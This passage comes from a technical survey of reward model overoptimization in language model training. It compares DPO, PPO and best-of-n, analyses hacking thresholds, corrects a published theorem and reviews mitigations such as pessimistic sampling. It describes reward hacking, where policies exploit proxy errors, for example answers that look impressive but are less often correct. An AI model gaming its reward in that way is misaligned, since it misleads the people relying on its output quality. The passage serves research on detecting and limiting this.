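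This comparison also used finished models and matched neither KL nor proxy score, so an earlier PPO checkpoint might have done better. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the PPO model beat its starting model in 50.8% of comparisons halfway through training and 46.8% at the end. The gain at the halfway point was small, so stopping early might not have been enough for PPO to overtake DPO, although that test used a different reward model.

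Dai and colleagues' result shows only that their DPO run ended in a better state than an unrestrained PPO run. They argue that DPO avoids overoptimization because it has no reward model to exploit, but that claim is too strong, since DPO's quality also rises and then falls.

### Reward quality, model ability and fresh feedback

The quality of the reward model could explain much of the disagreement. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point out that PPO beat DPO in studies with a strong reward signal, including Xu and colleagues' tests on code. DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was a briefly trained GPT-2. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in tuning and the KL penalty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward model.

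The policy's ability also matters, because online training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 32.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. It would have fallen further behind at equal compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised training and about 50% for DPO. The paper suggests that the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from them.

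Policies trained with the same KL coefficient can still move different distances from the reference model. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to output audio settings in a fixed format, using the same KL coefficients for offline DPO and online GRPO. DPO broke the format when the coefficient was low, while GRPO followed it 100% of the time, even with a coefficient of zero. However, GRPO training penalized every formatting error, while DPO learned only from its preference pairs. The difference might be smaller in a test that matched how far the policies moved or gave DPO examples of its own errors.

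Online training has a clearer advantage when it can collect new labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) trained a protein structure model with online and offline DPO, giving both versions the same number of queries to an "oracle" that scored the model's predictions. With 100 queries, the two did about equally well. With 1,000, the online version averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect structure, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. This advantage may not carry over to PPO with a fixed reward model, because PPO's extra samples add no information about what people prefer.

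### Why a reward model may be easier to learn than a policy

Online training should have no advantage if its extra samples add no new information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for an ideal case, where reward models and the policies' implicit rewards can express exactly the same functions and training always finds the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, training a reward model and then doing KL-penalised reinforcement learning gives the same policy as DPO, however few preference pairs there are.

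Their experiments nevertheless found a gap. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries and used the DPO loss throughout. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
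|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not listed |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The comparison matched human data and training steps. One pass of online DPO used as many updates as one pass of offline DPO, and the two-stage run used as many as two offline passes. The comparison did not match KL, so the online policies may have gained partly by moving farther from the reference. Given Tang and colleagues' results at equal KL, some advantage would probably remain if KL were matched. Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also have given the online policy clearer contrasts than the human-labelled pairs.

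Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation–verification gap. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model can learn to judge well from limited preference data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO must search all policies, including many that fit the same preference pairs but correspond to needlessly complicated rewards.

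In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and making it larger than the policy didn't help. Judging summaries well therefore seems to require a smaller model than writing them well does.

The hypothesis also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways:

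- **Two-word summaries:** these are much easier to write. Adding online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- **ROUGE-L:** the model can't see the reference summary behind this version of ROUGE, so predicting the score is about as hard as writing the reference. Adding online DPO changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs came from the policy itself, which already removes much of the mismatch that hurts offline training. But Swamy and colleagues found that the gap on ordinary summaries persisted with other sources of training responses, so mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

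In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also attributes much of iterative DPO's advantage to its separate preference model. Zhang trained such a model and transferred its predicted probabilities to an offline policy, which then performed about as well as iterative DPO with roughly 42% less training time. Zhang compared benchmark scores and training time, and the result might differ at equal KL.

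A separate preference model also labeled Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, but the data did little to help offline IPO. Those labels recorded only which response won, whereas Zhang's method used probabilities. That difference might explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

### When neither model can represent the ideal answer

Reinforcement learning and DPO can also stop being equivalent when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights represents the function it should learn. Shi and colleagues compared the policies that each method would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They scored each policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

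| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Reinforcement learning does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, reinforcement learning finds the best available policy because it directly maximises the right reward. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, and that policy may produce worse responses. Online sampling doesn't always fix this. When only the reward model is limited, reinforcement learning optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the ideal policy.

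If the reward model and the policy are both limited but can express the same rewards, reinforcement learning and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Fresh samples let online DPO improve its implicit reward on responses the current policy generates, whereas the reward model in reinforcement learning stays fixed.

These rankings are for a fixed β and a score that includes KL. The order could change if the policies were matched by KL or judged by true reward alone. The analysis also compares only final policies, so it can't be used to predict when quality will start to fall during training.

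Shi and colleagues give a more specific reason why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose each token before it knows how the response will end. The ideal policy applies exponential tilting to one token at a time, with a value q in place of the reward. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token,

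q = β · log( average of exp(q_next/β) over next tokens from the reference policy )

Even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose β = 1 and, after a certain first token, the reference policy is equally likely to finish with a response whose reward is 2 or one whose reward is 0. The value of q for that first token is log((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43. A reward model needs to learn only the rewards 2 and 0, but the policy must also learn 1.43, which depends on how the reference policy tends to continue.

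This can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task with d features, only k of which affect the first token's reward. They define error as the average squared mistake in the estimated difference between two responses' rewards. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this simplicity has an error of at most about √(k·log d / n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n.

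The guarantee applies only to fairly small datasets, because DPO's minimum error exceeds the reward model's maximum error only while n is below about d²/(k·log d), ignoring constants. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is roughly 14,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, the bounds no longer show which method is more accurate. The guarantee also requires training the reward model with a penalty that favours using few features, which the standard loss doesn't include.

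Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and overall quality. Explicit reward models learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when data was scarce. In separate runs, reinforcement learning outperformed online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they deliberately weakened the reward model.

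## Why best-of-n improves quality and then harms it

Best-of-n is the easiest of the three methods to analyse because the distribution of its responses has a short formula. The curve of gold reward against n depends only on the average gold reward of responses at each position in the proxy's ranking.

### Gold reward as an average over the ranking

As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be a response's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, so that the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). If g(u) is the mean gold reward of responses at position u, then

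gold(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The density is the same for every prompt, so g can be an average over many prompts. This formula, like the KL formula, assumes that repeated responses are rare.

For large n, the chosen response falls in the top 1/n of the ranking about 63% of the time and in the top 3/n about 95% of the time. Increasing n from 100 to 1,000 therefore shifts the choice from roughly the top 1% of responses to the top 0.1%. If g rises all the way to u = 1, extra samples always help. Gold reward falls only if some highly ranked responses are worse than responses ranked below them.

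Suppose the proxy ranks 99% of responses perfectly but puts the worst ones at the very top, so that g(u) = u up to u = 0.99 and g(u) = −1 above it. The integral is then

gold(n) = (n/(n+1)) · 0.99^(n+1) − (1 − 0.99^n)

The first term comes from the correctly ranked responses. The second is the probability that the n draws include at least one of the bad responses, in which case best-of-n returns a bad one.

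| n | Average position in the proxy's ranking | Chance of returning a bad response | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 6% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 0.04 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92% | −0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 6, and by n = 64 it is far below that of a single random draw. The chance of a bad response grows steadily from the start, but at first the good responses improve enough to outweigh this.

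If bad responses make up a small share p instead of 1%, the gold reward near the peak is roughly n/(n+1) − 2np, which is highest at n = 1/√(2p) − 1. The best n is 6 when p is 1% and about 70 when p is 0.01%. Making bad responses a hundred times rarer raises the best n only about tenfold because each extra sample adds less quality among the good responses than the one before.

### How fast quality can rise

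Now suppose that the gold reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that the proxy adds independent, normally distributed error, as in the earlier account of selection on noise. Then g(u) = ρ·σ·Φ⁻¹(u), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward and Φ⁻¹ converts a position in the ranking into a number of standard deviations. This function rises all the way to the top, so the gold reward never falls. Its average under best-of-n is

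gold(n) = ρ·σ·m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For large n, m(n) is approximately √(2 log n) and the KL divergence is approximately log n − 1. The gold reward therefore grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, like the early part of the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. Much heavier-tailed errors would fill the top of the ranking with lucky mistakes, and g would sink back towards the average.

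A ceiling on what any method can gain follows from the derivation of exponential tilting in the first section. For any policy, the average reward minus β times its KL divergence K is at most β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. For a normal reward, Z = exp(σ²/(2β²)), so

average reward ≤ β·K + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

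average reward ≤ σ·√(2K)

Exponential tilting by the gold reward reaches this ceiling exactly. Best-of-n comes close when its proxy is perfect:

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain, in units of σ | Ceiling, in units of σ | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |

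The square root also appears when the reward isn't normally distributed. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) derive a ceiling of √(K/2) on the gain when the reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is σ·√(2K) with σ = 1/2. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling also reduces to σ·√(2K) when preference data is plentiful.

### Why rare exploits stay rare

Best-of-n limits the damage from very rare bad responses because it makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a response's probability under best-of-n as its probability under the reference policy multiplied by n·Q^(n−1). Q is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that rank no higher than that response, so it is at most 1 and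 the multiplier is at most n.

This cap exists because best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. A response that the reference policy produces with probability p appears among them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. A one-in-a-million response therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being the output of best-of-1,000, no matter how high its proxy score is.

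The cap also applies to groups of responses. A particular long response may be almost impossible to draw twice, but thousands of different responses can share the same flaw, such as needless length. An exploit becomes a serious problem for best-of-n once the total probability of the responses that share it approaches 1/n under the reference policy.

### Near-optimal win rates

Best-of-n also uses its KL divergence efficiently. Gui and colleagues measure this by win rate against the reference policy, where the response with the higher reward wins. The best of n draws beats one further draw with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest reward. Best-of-64 therefore wins 98.5% of the time.

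Gui and colleagues find the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence by replacing the reward with the response's position in the ranking. The optimal policy then exponentially tilts the original model's distribution by that position. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the win rate is about 66.7% for best-of-n and 67.6% for the optimal policy.

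These win rates apply when the reward used to choose responses also decides the winner. With an imperfect proxy, best-of-n is nearly optimal only at winning by that proxy, so its efficiency does not protect against overoptimization. In the example above, best-of-64 wins 98.5% of comparisons by proxy reward but only about 52% by gold reward.

Gui and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate best-of-8 with a single sample per answer. They used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters and drew eight responses to each training prompt. The training loss raised the probability of the best response and added an IPO term for the best and worst of the eight. Their formula sets the IPO target at about 18 nats for n = 8, so the target needs no tuning. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the policy won about 85% of comparisons with the reference policy, while DPO and IPO policies with similar win rates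 wrote responses nearly twice as long.

The same reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so this experiment shows efficient optimisation in a setting with no proxy error. Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage of online over offline training may be artificial because their offline method did so well, but they did not compare it with an online method.

### The hacking threshold

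Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the optimisation strength beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. In the example above, the threshold is n = 6. They attribute the fall to the winner's curse, but that effect alone only makes the proxy overstate the quality of the chosen response. For the true reward to fall, g must also decline somewhere near the top of the ranking.

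Because n must be a whole number, best-of-n can adjust its strength only in steps. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the strength continuous. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The position of the chosen response then has density

(μ·u + 1) · exp(μ·(u − 1))

When Best-of-Poisson and exponential tilting have the same average proxy reward, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. Khalaf and colleagues therefore describe Best-of-Poisson as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that takes little compute. The result assumes that the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Converting raw scores to positions in the ranking achieves this, but tilting by position can differ greatly from tilting by the raw scores that PPO usually optimises.

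Their HedgeTune algorithm looks for the threshold. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, which could come from a more expensive reward model or a language model acting as a judge. It converts the proxy scores to positions and finds the n at which the slope of the gold curve is zero:

∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

In the example, the solution is n ≈ 6.3, which HedgeTune would round to 6. HedgeTune also works for Best-of-Poisson and for soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). With a large λ, soft best-of-n behaves like ordinary best-of-n, and with λ = 0 it chooses uniformly among the n responses.

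Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 responses to a single Reddit post. They constructed the true reward to match the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ had a true reward 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Because they built the decline into the test, the result shows what tuning can recover but is little evidence of how often real proxies fail this way.

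They then used the 12,600 responses per prompt released by Coste and colleagues, scored by the AlpacaFarm gold model and by proxies with 44 million parameters. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n, μ or λ kept it near its peak. With some proxies, optimisation lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to optimise at all.

### Curves with several turning points

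HedgeTune relies on the claim that there is only one turning point to find. Khalaf and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. As stated in the 2025 paper, the theorem is false. A counterexample is

g(u) = 1 + sin( log(−log u) )

which always lies between 0 and 2. Under best-of-n, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so increasing n only shifts log(−log u) down by log n. Averaging the sine gives

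gold(n) = 1 − 0.52 · sin(log n + 0.30)

The gold reward falls until n is about 4, rises until about 82, falls until about 1,900, and keeps oscillating. Each turning point occurs at an n about 23 times the previous one. The function g oscillates infinitely often near u = 0 and u = 1, but flattening it very close to those points would leave the first few turning points in place.

A small change to the earlier example also gives a counterexample to the theorem. If the top 1% of responses have a gold reward of u − 2 instead of −1, the average gold reward still rises from 0.48 to 0.74 at n = 6 and falls to about −1 by n = 1,000, but then it rises very slightly, which is a second turning point. Adding 2 to every reward would make them all non-negative without changing the curve's shape. The slope of g is positive at both ends, and under Khalaf and colleagues' Corollary 3 that pattern counts as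 steady improvement. The slopes at the two ends therefore can't show whether best-of-n will harm quality in between.

The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign across a family of distributions, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a function that itself changes with n.

The result does hold for best-of-n if g has a single peak. For any constant c, g(u) − c then changes sign at most twice, and if it changes twice, it goes from negative to positive to negative. Because g(u) − c doesn't depend on n, Karlin's theorem applies, so gold(n) − c also changes sign at most twice, in the same order. Since this is true for every c, gold(n) has at most one peak. The original example meets the condition because g rises until u = 0.99 and then drops once.

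With real proxies, the gold reward may not have a single peak as n grows, especially on individual prompts. In Gao and colleagues' riddle about something full of holes that holds water, the gold reward of the chosen answer rose, fell and rose again. Averaging over many prompts makes a single peak more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. If there are several turning points, HedgeTune could settle on a smaller peak or even a low point. Plotting the whole curve is safer, and it can be calculated from the same scored responses with Gao and colleagues' formula for a ranked pool.

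### Average error and coverage

The quantile formula gives an exact curve when g is known. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study what best-of-n can guarantee when a developer knows only the proxy's average accuracy. They measure the proxy's error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. Regret is the average true reward of a comparison policy, such as an ideal one, minus that of the method.

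The guarantee also depends on coverage, or how much probability the reference policy gives to good responses. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient C as the ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. A larger C means worse coverage. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses are good and the comparison policy samples only from those, in the same proportions. Each good response is then 50 times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference policy, so C = 50.

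If R is the maximum possible reward, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n

ignoring constant factors and provided that n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that the sample includes a good response. The second grows as n rises, and it follows from the cap described above. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by at most n, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n, and a typical error by √n.

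Balancing the two terms gives a best n proportional to ε^(−2/3), ignoring logarithms, and a regret bound proportional to ε^(2/3). Reducing the proxy's error by a factor of eight therefore reduces this bound by only a factor of four. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n, there is a problem on which best-of-n does no better than this rate. No method can guarantee a regret below about √C · ε, a limit that would fall by a factor of eight with the same reduction in error.

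They also prove a lower bound for large n, which they say shows that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking. The reason is clearest when all of the proxy's error falls on a share 1/n of the responses. If the mean squared error is ε², the proxy must overrate each of these responses by ε·√n. The n draws include at least one of them about 63% of the time, and best-of-n returns it if the proxy scores it highest. The expected loss is therefore proportional to ε·√n.

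The theorem guarantees that for each n there is some problem where best-of-n harms quality, but the problem can be different for each n. A large n therefore doesn't have to harm quality with every imperfect proxy. With normal errors, for example, the gold reward never falls. A developer who knows only the average error can't rule out a fall, but predicting one requires knowing g near the top of the ranking.

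Best-of-n has a better guarantee when the reference policy covers every response of the comparison policy well, rather than only on average. If the comparison policy makes no response more than C∞ times as likely as the reference policy does, then an n of about C∞ · log(R/ε) is enough to keep regret to at most about ε·√C∞, apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound has the best possible dependence on ε.

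### Limiting the weight on top-ranked responses

In best-of-n, the same number sets both the amount of computation and the cap on how much more likely a response can become. Huang and colleagues separate these in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to multiply each response's reference probability by

w = max( 0, (proxy reward − c)/β )

where β sets the strength of the regularisation and c makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more severely than KL divergence does. The algorithm works in three steps:

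1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and use their proxy rewards to estimate c.
2. Consider responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to w.
3. Return the first response accepted.

The weight w never exceeds roughly R/β, however many responses the algorithm draws. In the example where the top 1% of responses are bad, with position in the ranking as the proxy reward, β = 0.06 gives a maximum weight of about 5.8 and an expected gold reward of 0.77. Best-of-n peaks at 0.74 and falls to −1 by n = 1,000, while the pessimistic method stays near 0.77 as n grows. With a much smaller β, the pessimistic method would favour the bad responses too, so a developer still has to choose β well.

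Once n is large enough, Huang and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed β does not weaken as n grows further. With the best β, the regret is at most about √C · ε, the best rate any method can guarantee. Actual performance can still decline as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

They tested both methods on GSM8K with up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy when both methods had the full 8,192:

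| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral 7B, best-of-n | Mistral 7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made both policies less accurate than without optimisation, but with the two largest reward models it matched or beat the pessimistic method. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples. When n was well tuned, best-of-n performed similarly to the pessimistic method. They attribute this to GSM8K answers being either right or wrong, which makes C and C∞ equal for a policy that samples only correct answers. In that case, the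 theory predicts that best-of-n should do nearly as well as possible.

Soft best-of-n also limits the weight on top-ranked responses. In the example, with λ = 7, its expected gold reward approaches about 0.72 as n grows. This is slightly below the peak of ordinary best-of-n but far above the value ordinary best-of-n reaches at large n, so softening helps most when n is already too large.

Aminian and colleagues study when soft best-of-n does better than best-of-n, which always takes the response with the highest proxy reward. They convert the proxy and true rewards to ranks between 0 and 1. Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-n depends on the proxy's largest error on any response. Their bound for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of the errors instead, but it has an extra term, log(C*)/λ, because soft best-of-n sometimes picks a response with a lower proxy reward. C* is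 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a best possible response.

Softening therefore has the smaller upper bound on regret when the proxy's worst errors are much larger than its typical errors and good responses are not too rare. Taking the maximum has the smaller bound if the proxy is perfect. But a smaller bound doesn't prove that the regret itself is smaller. The bounds also depend on the probability of the single highest-scoring response, which can be extremely small for long text. A bound can then exceed 1, the largest possible regret on this scale.

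The bounds can't explain why quality falls, either. Aminian and colleagues' bound for best-of-n improves as n grows, whereas Huang and colleagues' bound eventually worsens. The two are compatible because Aminian's bound uses the largest error and Huang's uses the average error, but only Huang's allows for a decline caused by extra samples.

Aminian and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to answer prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and a language model scored how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n scores fell at large n and softening reduced the decline, but all the scores were between about 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, so the choice of reward model mattered far more than softening did.

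### Changing the ranking

Softening and chi-squared regularisation keep the proxy's ranking but put less weight on the highest-ranked responses. A developer can also change the ranking, which changes g. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike, including good ones. Its alternative is to subtract a separate uncertainty penalty from each response's proxy reward and then run ordinary best-of-n.

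The uncertainty estimate comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so its error serves as the penalty. Training it requires prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with the OASST reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy with standard best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. The higher peak suggests that the penalty improved the ranking as well as delaying the decline.

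The penalty was less effective on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, because the network had trained only on GSM8K responses. Best-of-n accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it. Choosing the response with the lowest penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best, with accuracy peaking at 22.9% and ending at 22.1%. The reward model ranked responses on these tasks so poorly that using it helped little even at small n.

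## Why reinforcement learning follows a different curve

The PPO policies that Gao and colleagues trained used roughly ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n, although in theory reinforcement learning should overoptimize in much the same way. The exact optimum of KL-penalised training is exponential tilting, and when Aouad and colleagues applied tilting and best-of-n to the same pools of responses, the peak gold reward followed nearly the same law. The mismatch arises because trained policies differ from the exact optimum, and because that optimum resembles best-of-n only when the proxy reward has no extreme values.

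### How close the ideal policy is to best-of-n

Best-of-n and tilting both reweight the reference policy's responses according to proxy reward alone. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at position u in the proxy's ranking by n·u^(n−1), while tilting multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the two methods are identical if the reward is r = log u and 1/β = n − 1, because exp((n − 1)·log u) = u^(n−1). With other rewards they differ, sometimes only slightly.

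Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training. This can happen if the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to good and bad responses, because the differences that drive the policy's updates are then tiny.

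The tilting formula also describes only the end point of training. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the cost of missing it. In the notation used here, a policy π falls short of the best possible penalised reward by

β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

where π_β is the tilted policy. If β is 0.02, a policy 10 nats away from the tilted one loses only 0.2 units of penalised reward. A PPO run can therefore nearly maximise its objective and still end far from the ideal policy.

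In Gao and colleagues' main runs, the penalty coefficient β was zero. Aminian and colleagues treat the policy with the highest reward as the limit of tilting when the penalty goes to zero. A perfect optimiser would eventually reach that policy, but the tilting formula doesn't determine the path it would take or where it would be when a developer stopped it.

### KL that earns no reward

A trained policy can use KL on changes that don't affect the proxy reward. The chain rule for KL divergence separates these changes from the rest:

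KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the two policies' distributions of proxy reward + average KL among responses with equal proxy reward

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* uses this rule to show that a tilted policy's KL is entirely in the first term. The same is true of best-of-n when ties are negligible, because it multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal proxy reward by the same factor. PPO doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a response contains 20 independent choices between two equally likely wordings, and the proxy scores both wordings the same. A policy that always makes the same choices adds 20·log 2, or about 14 nats, of KL without gaining any proxy reward. The overoptimized summaries that Stiennon and colleagues found, nearly all of which followed one template, look like an extreme case.

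Drift of this kind can arise even without random noise. Consider a policy that is just a table of responses, with one adjustable weight on the log scale for each. The gradient of the average reward with respect to response i's weight is

p_i · (r_i − average reward)

where p_i is the response's current probability. Common responses therefore receive larger updates than rare ones with the same reward. Suppose response A has a probability of 89% and a reward of 0, while B and C have probabilities of 10% and 1% and both have a reward of 1. By the time small gradient steps have raised the combined probability of B and C to 90%, B has 89% and C has 1%. Tilting would keep B ten times as likely as C, at 82% and 8%.

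The gradient steps use only 0.05 nats more than tilting in this example, but a long response involves hundreds of token choices. The calculation illustrates a possible mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect, because PPO also rescales and limits its updates. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much of PPO's KL comes from such drift.

KL grows with the square of the number of PPO steps, which explains how quickly PPO uses KL but not why it gets less reward per nat. If every step moves the mean of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations in the same direction, the KL after t steps is t²δ²/2. If the directions are random and independent, the average KL is only tδ²/2. Quadratic growth therefore suggests that PPO's updates pushed fairly steadily in one direction. But a steady push can also raise the reward in proportion to t, and so to the square root of KL, just as ideal tilting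 does with a normal reward.

### Breaking the correlation between proxy and quality

Tilting and best-of-n reweight a model's responses by proxy reward alone, so they don't change the average quality of responses at any given proxy score. PPO changes the model's weights, which can alter that average, for example by making the model write impressive answers that are less often correct.

Erik Jenner suggested a comparison in the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022). Suppose the proxy X and the quality Y are normally distributed, with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-1,000 sampling on X raises the average X by 3.24 and the average Y by half as much, 1.62, because the regression line of Y on X has a slope of 0.5.

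Now change the distribution directly, by moving its means and leaving its variances and correlation alone. If the mean of X rises by a and the mean of Y by b, the KL divergence is

KL = a²/2 + (b − 0.5a)² / 1.5

The first term is the cost of raising the proxy. The second is the cost of leaving the regression line.

| Change | Gain in X | Gain in Y | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 on X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
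| Move both means along the regression line | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.2 |
| Move only the mean of X | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Raise the mean of X and lower the mean of Y | 3.24 | −1.62 | 12.2 |

Tilting by X only moves both means along the regression line. Best-of-n also narrows the spread of X, which takes additional KL. An ideal reinforcement learner would therefore use slightly less KL than best-of-n, which makes PPO's much larger KL more surprising.

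A KL budget does little to prevent the harmful changes. At 59 nats, ten times the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, a policy with the same gain in X has about 54 nats left. It could use them all to change a feature unrelated to either X or Y and keep the gain of 1.62 in quality, or it could use them to lower Y to about 7.4 standard deviations below where it started. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, so only comparing proxy and gold reward can distinguish them.

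In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n and PPO reached similar gold rewards at equal proxy reward. If PPO had raised only the proxy reward, the gold reward would have stayed flat, so PPO did not completely break the correlation between them there. Early in training, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n did, which could mean that it weakened the correlation somewhat.

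Dai and colleagues found a clearer sign that PPO can change quality without changing the proxy reward. One of the methods they tested, CPPO, constrains training to keep the proxy reward near a chosen threshold. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Under best-of-n with a fixed reference policy and proxy, holding the average proxy reward constant fixes n, and therefore the gold reward. With PPO, stopping the proxy reward from rising does not necessarily stop overoptimization.

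### The 2022 debate over reinforcement learning and filtering

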